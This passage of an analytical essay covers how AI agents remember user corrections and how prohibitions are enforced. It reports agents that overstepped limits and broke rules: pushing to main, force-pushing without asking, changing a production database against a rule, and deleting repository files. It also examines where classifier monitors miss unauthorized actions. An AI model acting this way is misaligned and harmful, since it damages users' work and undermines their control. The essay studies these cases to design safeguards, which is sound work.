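The search gives each lesson a scope, because the agent applies it only to documents that resemble the one the user corrected.

Gao and colleagues tested this across 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the agent and a second copy as the simulated user. The agent summarized five kinds of document in one task and wrote emails from four kinds of notes in the other. The user had a different preference for each kind. For example, it wanted news articles summarized as children's stories and Wikipedia pages as bullet points. The agent didn't know these preferences or which kind of document it had received.

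| Method | Total editing, summaries | Total editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, learned in the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The two methods that applied one preference to everything caused 20% and 35% more editing on summaries than learning nothing, although the 35% figure varied widely between runs. They helped on emails, perhaps because the four email preferences had more in common.

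CIPHER still often inferred the wrong preference. On summaries, its description was closer to the correct preference than to the others in 48% to 57% of rounds, depending on the version, compared with 20% by chance. On emails, the version that needed the least editing scored lowest on this measure, at 36%. Either a description can be useful without closely matching the researchers' wording, or the measure is too crude to detect a good match.

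Similarity between documents would be a risky guide to which emails an approval rule covers. An email to the bookkeeper about Acme's invoices may resemble the original email to Acme more than a short greeting to a new client does. Edits also can't reveal such a rule, because they show only how the consultant wants an email to read, and in the Acme case she never saw a draft to edit.

### Twenty sessions with the same user

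Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, tested whether explicit corrections reduce the need for further ones. Their benchmark has 100 simulated users, each with a persona and three preferences about how an agent should communicate, such as keeping answers to at most three sentences or ending with a summary. Each user worked with the agent on 20 problems from each of five collections, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Each problem had its own session, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent.

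In each session, the simulated user, played by Llama-3.3-70B, described the problem and kept a private draft of the answer. The user improved the draft if the agent's reply was helpful and followed the preferences. If the reply broke a preference, the user left the draft unchanged and told the agent what to fix. The session ended when the user was satisfied or after ten exchanges.

Afterwards, the agent reviewed the conversation and its existing notes, then rewrote the notes. Its instructions were to record each preference, when it applied and what had satisfied it, and not to invent preferences. The next session began with all the notes in the system prompt. At each turn, a model also picked out the notes relevant to the current request and supplied them again. After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth the length of the conversations.

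The table compares agents with and without these notes. Task success is the share of problems where the user's final draft was correct, and corrections are the times the user had to enforce a preference.

| Model | Task success without / with notes | Corrections per session without / with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% / 46.4% | 2.98 / 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% / 45.5% | 3.00 / 2.65 |
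| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% / 35.5% | 2.63 / 2.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% / 35.2% | 2.67 / 2.62 |

Notes reduced corrections for every model, but hardly at all for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose task success also fell slightly. With Llama-3.3-70B, the agent's advantage over one without notes grew fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off in the last ten. All four models are weak by current standards, so newer ones may learn more from the same conversations.

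Another condition helps separate learning a preference from following it. When Mehri and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the exact preferences at the start, users still made about 1.6 corrections per session. The notes therefore reduced corrections by roughly three quarters as much as full knowledge of the preferences did. Most of the remaining corrections were probably failures to follow a preference already in the agent's context, which better notes wouldn't prevent.

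The gain in task success depends partly on the simulation's assumption that a user learns nothing from a correct answer in the wrong format. A real person might use the answer anyway. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this difference and chose the design to isolate the effect of preferences. The drop in corrections depends less directly on this assumption.

The researchers also compared the notes with the conversations themselves. On the medical problems, supplying every earlier conversation gave 44.1% task success and 2.22 corrections per session, compared with 50.0% and 1.92 for notes. On the logic problems, supplying the last three conversations led to fewer corrections than notes did (1.68 against 1.89), but task success was lower. The lower correction count contradicts the researchers' statement that notes did better on every measure.

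The benchmark mainly tests whether an agent follows the same preferences when they come up again. The problem changes each time, but it comes from the same collection, and the same three preferences apply throughout. An agent that applied every note to everything would do no worse, so the benchmark can't detect whether an agent applies preferences where they don't belong. Mehri and colleagues leave preferences that vary by context or change over time to future work.

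### The study with people

Nineteen people from a university also tried the agent. Each completed three sessions in a row under four conditions: coding only or a mix of writing, mathematics and coding, each with and without memory. The participants adopted preferences that the researchers assigned and could add their own.

They rated on a five-point scale how well the agent followed their preferences. A 3 meant it followed all of them once told, a 4 meant it followed some without being told, and a 5 meant it followed all of them without being told.

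| Condition | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 3.00 | 4.05 | 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 2.95 | 2.47 | 2.63 |
| Mixed, with memory | 2.74 | 3.74 | 4.47 |
| Mixed, without memory | 2.79 | 2.84 | 2.74 |

Memory clearly helped after the first session. The mixed condition is a modest test of transfer, because someone who asked for a plan before an edited paragraph also wanted one before a piece of code. The agent's average rating in that condition reached 4.47. Yet some participants said the personalization felt weaker in mixed work, and others said restating a preference worked better than relying on the agent to remember it. With so few participants and only three sessions, the study can't resolve the difference between the ratings and the comments.

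Neither PRELUDE nor MultiSessionCollab tested a prohibition or gave the agent a tool for sending anything. The closest preference in MultiSessionCollab is for the agent to explain one small step at a time and get confirmation before continuing. An agent that ignores this only explains too much at once, and the user can ask again. Mehri and colleagues also left coding problems out of the benchmark because the simulated user didn't behave reliably on them. The purchasing agents that Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol studied did act on what they remembered, but their memories came from explicit permissions rather than from a complaint whose scope they had to infer.

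A direct test would give an agent an email tool and one complaint about emailing Acme without asking, then start new sessions in which the obvious next step is to email Acme, Hartmann or the bookkeeper. Control sessions without the complaint would show how often the agent asks first anyway. Repeating the test with a reason added to the complaint, such as "clients shouldn't see unapproved prices", would show whether the reason helps the agent apply the correction to new cases where it fits, or avoid applying it where it doesn't.

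### Rules added after each failure

Some users report that corrections don't carry over at all. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes building an app with Claude. In one session, the agent merged a fix without waiting for the automated tests. He objected and it apologized, but it then pushed another change straight to main. After he objected again, it saved the note "Never push directly to main."

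His instruction file had grown to more than 500 lines by then. Many of its rules came from particular incidents, and some were emphatic, such as "No database triggers. EVER." He writes that the agent kept making errors the existing rules didn't cover and that, by his count, its memory prevented no mistakes.

The incident is mostly a failure to carry a correction over to a new situation. Skipping the tests and pushing to main are different actions, but both are wrong because someone or something should check code before it reaches users. Meiklejohn also writes of saving a note against pushing to main "and then pushing to main in the same session". In his account, however, the push comes before the note, and the agent had saved no such rule after an earlier incident in which three emergency changes were pushed to main. His account is therefore better evidence of missing notes and corrections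 that didn't carry over than of disobedience to a saved note.

The programmer who described the three-part notes had a milder experience. Before Claude had automatic memory, he told it to combine its commits into one before opening a pull request, and two days later it again submitted one with three commits. He says memory has helped since then, but "some of the time I'm reminding it again".

One such report is enough to show that a saved rule doesn't guarantee compliance, provided the rule was in the context when the agent broke it. But these reports can't show how often an agent breaks the rule, because users rarely count the times it applied and the agent followed it. For the same reason, Meiklejohn couldn't know that his agent's memory had prevented no mistakes.

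Repeated breaches also don't show that stronger wording is useless. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on one occasion in ten and the rule applies 20 times a month. The chance of at least one breach in a month is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If new wording halves the rate, the chance is still

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A user who rewrites the rule after every breach will therefore still see it broken in most months, even if rewriting halves the breach rate. That reduction is useful for a convention, but a 64% chance of a breach each month is far too high for a prohibition when the first breach could destroy a database.

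Users can't easily tell why an agent broke an instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code to faults in the agent software. One fault began on 26 March. After a session had been idle for over an hour, the software kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Meiklejohn published his essay the next day, so this fault can't explain most of what he describes, but it could explain similar complaints from that spring.

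Asking an agent why it broke a rule doesn't establish the cause. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a user asked the model why it kept breaking rules such as "ask first". It answered that its training to be helpful led it to fix problems immediately. That may be correct, and it fits the finding that agents do worse on rules that oppose their defaults. But the model gave this explanation afterwards, to a user who already suspected a deep cause, and it could have given the same one if the software had failed to load the rule.

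Adding a rule after each failure can also be a deliberate method. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a framework in which every accepted code review comment can become a line in a shared instruction file. The paper claims that this prevents known kinds of failure, not all possible ones. That is mainly a claim about recurrence, as defined above, so it is compatible with Meiklejohn's complaint that his agent kept making new errors.

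### Storing text or changing the model

All of these methods keep the user's correction as text. A company could instead fine-tune the model, which means changing its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Then the agent wouldn't need to find or load a note, and compaction couldn't remove the correction.

Gao and colleagues give several reasons for preferring text to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would be expensive, could worsen the model's performance on other tasks, and could undo safety properties that the maker tested before release. A user can also read a written preference and correct it. Their experiments didn't test these reasons, because every method they compared used the same unchanged model.

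MultiSessionCollab has some evidence on training models to take better notes while keeping each user's preferences in text. Mehri and colleagues fine-tuned the two smallest models, rewarding notes that covered everything the user had asked the agent to change. The training used different users and problems from the test. Qwen-2.5-7B then solved 39.6% of the problems with notes, up from 35.2%, and its users made 2.01 corrections per session, down from 2.62.

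The researchers also found that this training tended to damage other abilities, such as writing replies, and that they had to choose its settings carefully to limit the damage. This supports Gao and colleagues' concern, though the evidence comes from small models and one training method. It doesn't show how well a model would follow a single user's approval rule if the rule were trained into its weights.

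Fine-tuning wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the Acme complaint either. If a model were trained on that one correction, the consultant would have to try cases like Hartmann and the bookkeeper to find out how the model handles them. With a text note, she can open the file and change "Acme" to "any client". She can also delete the note when she no longer wants the rule, or copy it to another agent if she changes products.

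## A rule against pushing to main, written down and then enforced

A saved rule is easy to correct, but it can't block an action. Three users have described agents taking actions that the users wanted to control, and two of these users had a written rule beforehand.

In *Tell HN*, a January 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, xinbenlv described using Cursor with a Claude model. The project's rules told the agent to ask before any git operation. xinbenlv asked it to rebuild a series of dependent branches and resolve the conflicts. The agent did this correctly, then force-pushed the result without asking. A force push replaces the history on the server with the local one, so it can erase other people's work. The agent replied that a force push is expected after such an operation. xinbenlv found this reasonable but had written the rule so the agent would ask at that point. The post doesn't name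 the branch or mention any damage.

Early the same year, blooming reported a similar breach in a Cursor forum post, *Cursor Agent Knowingly Ignored Global Rules*. The user-level rule was "Do not push any code or files to remote linked/Production databases." An agent running GPT-5.2 Codex applied changes to the production database anyway. In its closing summary, the agent named the command and said it "violates your 'local-only' rule". blooming concluded that the agent hadn't read the rules, but this admission suggests that it had the rule in context, at least by the end. blooming had also approved a plan before the work began but didn't publish it, so the plan may have included the production change.

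In the most destructive case, no rule had been written down. In August 2026, a developer wrote on Karakun's blog that Claude Code, running Opus 5, had emptied the main branches of two of his repositories. He had asked for a script to tidy a settings file. While testing the script, the agent accidentally ran it for real, and it pushed a broken file to both branches. The agent then tried to undo this from a copy that held only the latest commit, where undoing that commit deletes every file. Without looking at the list of changes, it pushed the deletion of 151 files from one repository and 723 from the other. It later restored them all. One of the deletions had started a deployment of the live website, which failed only because the empty project couldn't be built.

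This developer used to push small changes to main himself and had left the branches unprotected for convenience, so his agent broke no instruction. He has since withdrawn the agent's permission to push to main. All three accounts were written by people describing something that went wrong for them, so they can't show how often agents break such rules.

### Four forms of one prohibition

"Never push to main" can be a line of text, a permission setting, a hook or a setting on the server.

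| Form | What the check looks at | What performs it | Honest mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in an instruction file | the next step, as the model understands it | the model doing the work | a forgotten rule, an emergency treated as an exception, a script that pushes as a side effect |
| Permission setting | the text of the command | the agent software | a push inside a script, a command in a form the setting doesn't cover |
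| Hook on commands | the command and anything else the program looks up | a program that the agent software runs | a push inside a script, a case its author didn't foresee |
| Branch protection | the target branch and the account | the server | a bad change that passes review, damage to other branches or systems |

The Karakun developer tested the first form on throwaway repositories. Without any rules about git, the agent pushed a routine change straight to main. With a rule that changes must go through a pull request, it created a branch. He then told it that production was down and the team was blocked. In 2 of 7 such runs, it pushed the fix to main despite the rule, though both fixes were correct. With only seven runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%, but the tests show that an agent can follow a written rule in routine work and break it when told there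 is an emergency.

He had also drafted rules against the mistakes that started the incident. When he replayed the task without those rules, the agent avoided the mistakes in all five runs, so he cut the rules. A single incident can be a poor guide to which rules an agent needs.

A permission setting doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Claude Code, the entry `Bash(git push *)` under "deny" or "ask" applies to commands that begin with `git push`. But it covers every branch, and a more specific "allow" entry can't make an exception, because Claude Code applies "deny" entries first, then "ask", then "allow". Narrowing the entry to main is unreliable because a plain `git push` sends the current branch without naming it. Anthropic says these entries cover the form of a command that Claude usually writes and aren't a security boundary.

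A hook of the kind that Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes can be more precise. It could look up the current branch and block a push only if that branch is main. When a hook blocks a command, the agent receives the reason. Anthropic notes that a hook that reports nothing hasn't approved the command, because the ordinary permission rules still apply. A reply to blooming included a short hook that blocks the database command from the incident.

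Neither a permission setting nor a hook of this kind would have stopped the first push in the Karakun case, because the command to be checked was one to run a test and didn't mention pushing. Git has its own hook that can catch such a push, because git runs it before a push no matter which program started it. The developer wrote one that blocks pushes to main from an agent's session but allows his own. He then repeated the emergency in 18 runs, and no push reached main. The hook has an override reserved for him. In the 12 runs that tested the override, the agent never used it, even when the instructions said that he was unreachable and had given the agent full authority.

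This hook protects only the machine it is installed on. Branch protection is a setting on the server that hosts the code, and it rejects direct pushes to main from every machine. The developer ranks it first among his safeguards. He believes that requiring a pull request with automated tests would have stopped both the broken file and the deletions. But an agent normally uses its owner's account, so the server can't tell them apart, and an exemption for the owner also exempts the agent. Giving the agent its own account solves this.

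Branch protection on main might not have helped xinbenlv, whose agent may have pushed to another branch. A setting that requires approval before any push would have covered that case. For blooming, the nearest equivalent is a read-only account for the production database, which the forum reply also recommends.

### Who counts as a client

"Ask before emailing clients" is harder to enforce than a rule against pushing to main, because a program can look up a branch's name, but whether someone is a client depends on a relationship between two people.

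When the rule is only a line in a file, the model has to answer that question using whatever it has read about the consultant's work. It will probably identify Hartmann as a client, but it may miss a former client who has just asked for a new quotation.

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a permission rule can name an individual tool from a connected service, such as the one that sends email. In Claude Code's settings file, a rule for a connected tool can't also specify the recipient, because the software skips such rules when it loads the file. An "ask" rule for the sending tool would therefore stop every email, to the bookkeeper as well as to clients, which is the broadest reading of her rule.

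A hook can compare the recipient's address with a list of clients and require confirmation if it finds a match. It will miss any address that isn't on the list, such as that of a client who signed yesterday, a client's private address, or a group address that includes a client. The consultant could instead list the people the agent may write to without asking, such as the bookkeeper, and require approval for everyone else. If that list is out of date, the agent will ask for approval unnecessarily rather than send an unwanted email.

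The email equivalent of branch protection would be an account or tool that can save drafts but can't send them. She would send every message herself, whoever the recipient was. This is the most reliable of the four, but it would save her much less time on routine correspondence than she hoped.

A setting or a hook also asks at the moment of sending, so her answer applies to the final version of the email.

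### A second model as the check

Makers of coding agents have added a check that falls between a written rule and a program. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a *classifier*, reviews actions before they run. It can interpret a phrase like "emailing clients", which pattern matching can't do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Omitting the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and omitting the tool results keeps out hostile text from web pages and files. A fast first stage clears or flags each action, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged ones.

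The classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so both it and the agent receive any prohibition written there. The classifier treats limits stated in conversation the same way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the example "wait until I review before deploying", which stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the software doesn't store such limits outside the conversation, so compaction can remove them.

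For a firmer limit, the consultant can write a rule for the classifier in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of rule. A "soft deny" blocks an action unless she explicitly requests that exact action, which suits an approval rule, and a "hard deny" blocks it even then. General requests don't count as consent, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push. The rule should name her clients or their email domains, because if the names are only in a spreadsheet, the classifier won't receive them even when the agent opens the file.

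Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary actions and 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the unauthorized ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the unauthorized actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

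In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but allowed the action because the user seemed to have consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In xinbenlv's case, too, a force push looked like a natural part of the request. A second model may therefore fail on the same ambiguous requests as the first.

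OpenAI's version for Codex, Auto-review, covers fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and Auto-review checks only actions that need approval to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of such requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. They don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

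Auto-review also changes who answers approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists connected tools that require approval among the actions the feature can handle. If the consultant sets her mail tool to require approval and then turns on Auto-review, a model may approve the email in her place, which defeats a rule meant to ensure that she reads the message first. In Claude Code's auto mode, an explicit "ask" rule still sends the request to the user.

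These error rates don't measure how well either system enforces user-written limits. The test cases were actions that the companies considered dangerous or unauthorized, and a user may want to forbid something that looks like neither, such as a polite email to a client. The defaults can also change. Claude Code's auto mode blocked all direct pushes to main before version 2.1.203. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed them by default but still blocks force pushes. Someone who had relied on the old default without writing a rule would have lost that protection in an update.

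### One breach in a hundred occasions

Suppose an agent keeps a prohibition on 99% of the occasions when it applies. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%.

To bring this below 1%, the agent would have to follow the rule about 99.99% of the time. Confirming that rate would take roughly 30,000 tests without a breach, far more than anyone has run for one prohibition.

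A second check helps considerably. If a classifier independently missed 17% of the breaches, the rate per occasion would fall from 1% to 0.17%. The chance of at least one breach in 100 occasions would then be about 16%, which is still high for a mistake like emptying a repository.

Independence is doubtful, however, because agents in public repositories followed most rules either always or never. Suppose the 99% average comes from 99 users whose agents always keep the prohibition and one whose agent never does. A randomly chosen user then has a 1% chance of seeing any breach, rather than 63%, but the user whose agent never complies sees 100 of them.

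Breaches may also cluster in particular situations. Suppose the agent breaks the rule only in emergencies, at the rate of 2 in 7 from the Karakun tests, and that 3.5% of all occasions are emergencies. The average is again 99%. A user with no emergencies sees no breaches, while one with four has a chance of

1 − (5/7)⁴ ≈ 74%.

This user can't learn much from months of good behaviour in routine work. Occasions within one session are also linked, because a rule that failed to load or was lost in compaction stays missing for the rest of the session.

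The two checks aren't independent either. The agent and the classifier read the same user's messages, so a vague request can mislead both, and the combined risk is probably higher than 16% if the individual rates are right. The 63% figure illustrates how quickly a small failure rate adds up, but it isn't a forecast for any one user.

### What approval requests cost

Even if written rules fail this often, requiring confirmation for everything would interrupt users too much. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. With Auto-review, only 3 interrupted anyone. An agent that stops 720 times can't work overnight, and its user may as well do much of the work herself.

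Users also judge permission prompts less well when they see many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment, however, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

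The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, and someone protecting her own clients would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the same conditions applied throughout. For the consultant, the decline suggests that a confirmation prompt for each client email will do more good if she isn't also confirming every file the agent opens.

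Some users respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. A user who requires approval for everything may therefore end up less protected than one who requires it for three actions. Claude Code limits this risk by applying "ask" and "deny" rules even in the mode that skips other prompts.

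Enforcement also blocks work that the user would have wanted. The two emergency pushes in the Karakun tests were correct, and when production is down, waiting for a branch to be approved prolongs the outage. The developer accepted that delay for his own projects. A hospital whose booking system has failed might prefer to let an on-call engineer approve the repair, so that the rule stays in force and the repair doesn't have to wait until morning.

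Many rules can't be turned into a program. How to apply "Ask me if a client might find this surprising" depends on the client, the message and the client's history with the user. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, argued in January 2026 that rule files and memory files "just add text" and that agents need enforcement. But several of its remedies are also text, such as a plan that the agent writes and checks off step by step, or relevant rules placed at the top of the prompt.

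Claude Code also offers hooks that ask a model a question, which could at least flag a surprising email. Such a hook would make mistakes, and the consultant would have to decide whether she would rather miss some of these emails or answer needless questions. For rules about tone and tact, she may do better to enforce only the requirement that she approve each email before it is sent. She can then check the draft herself for problems a program can't detect.
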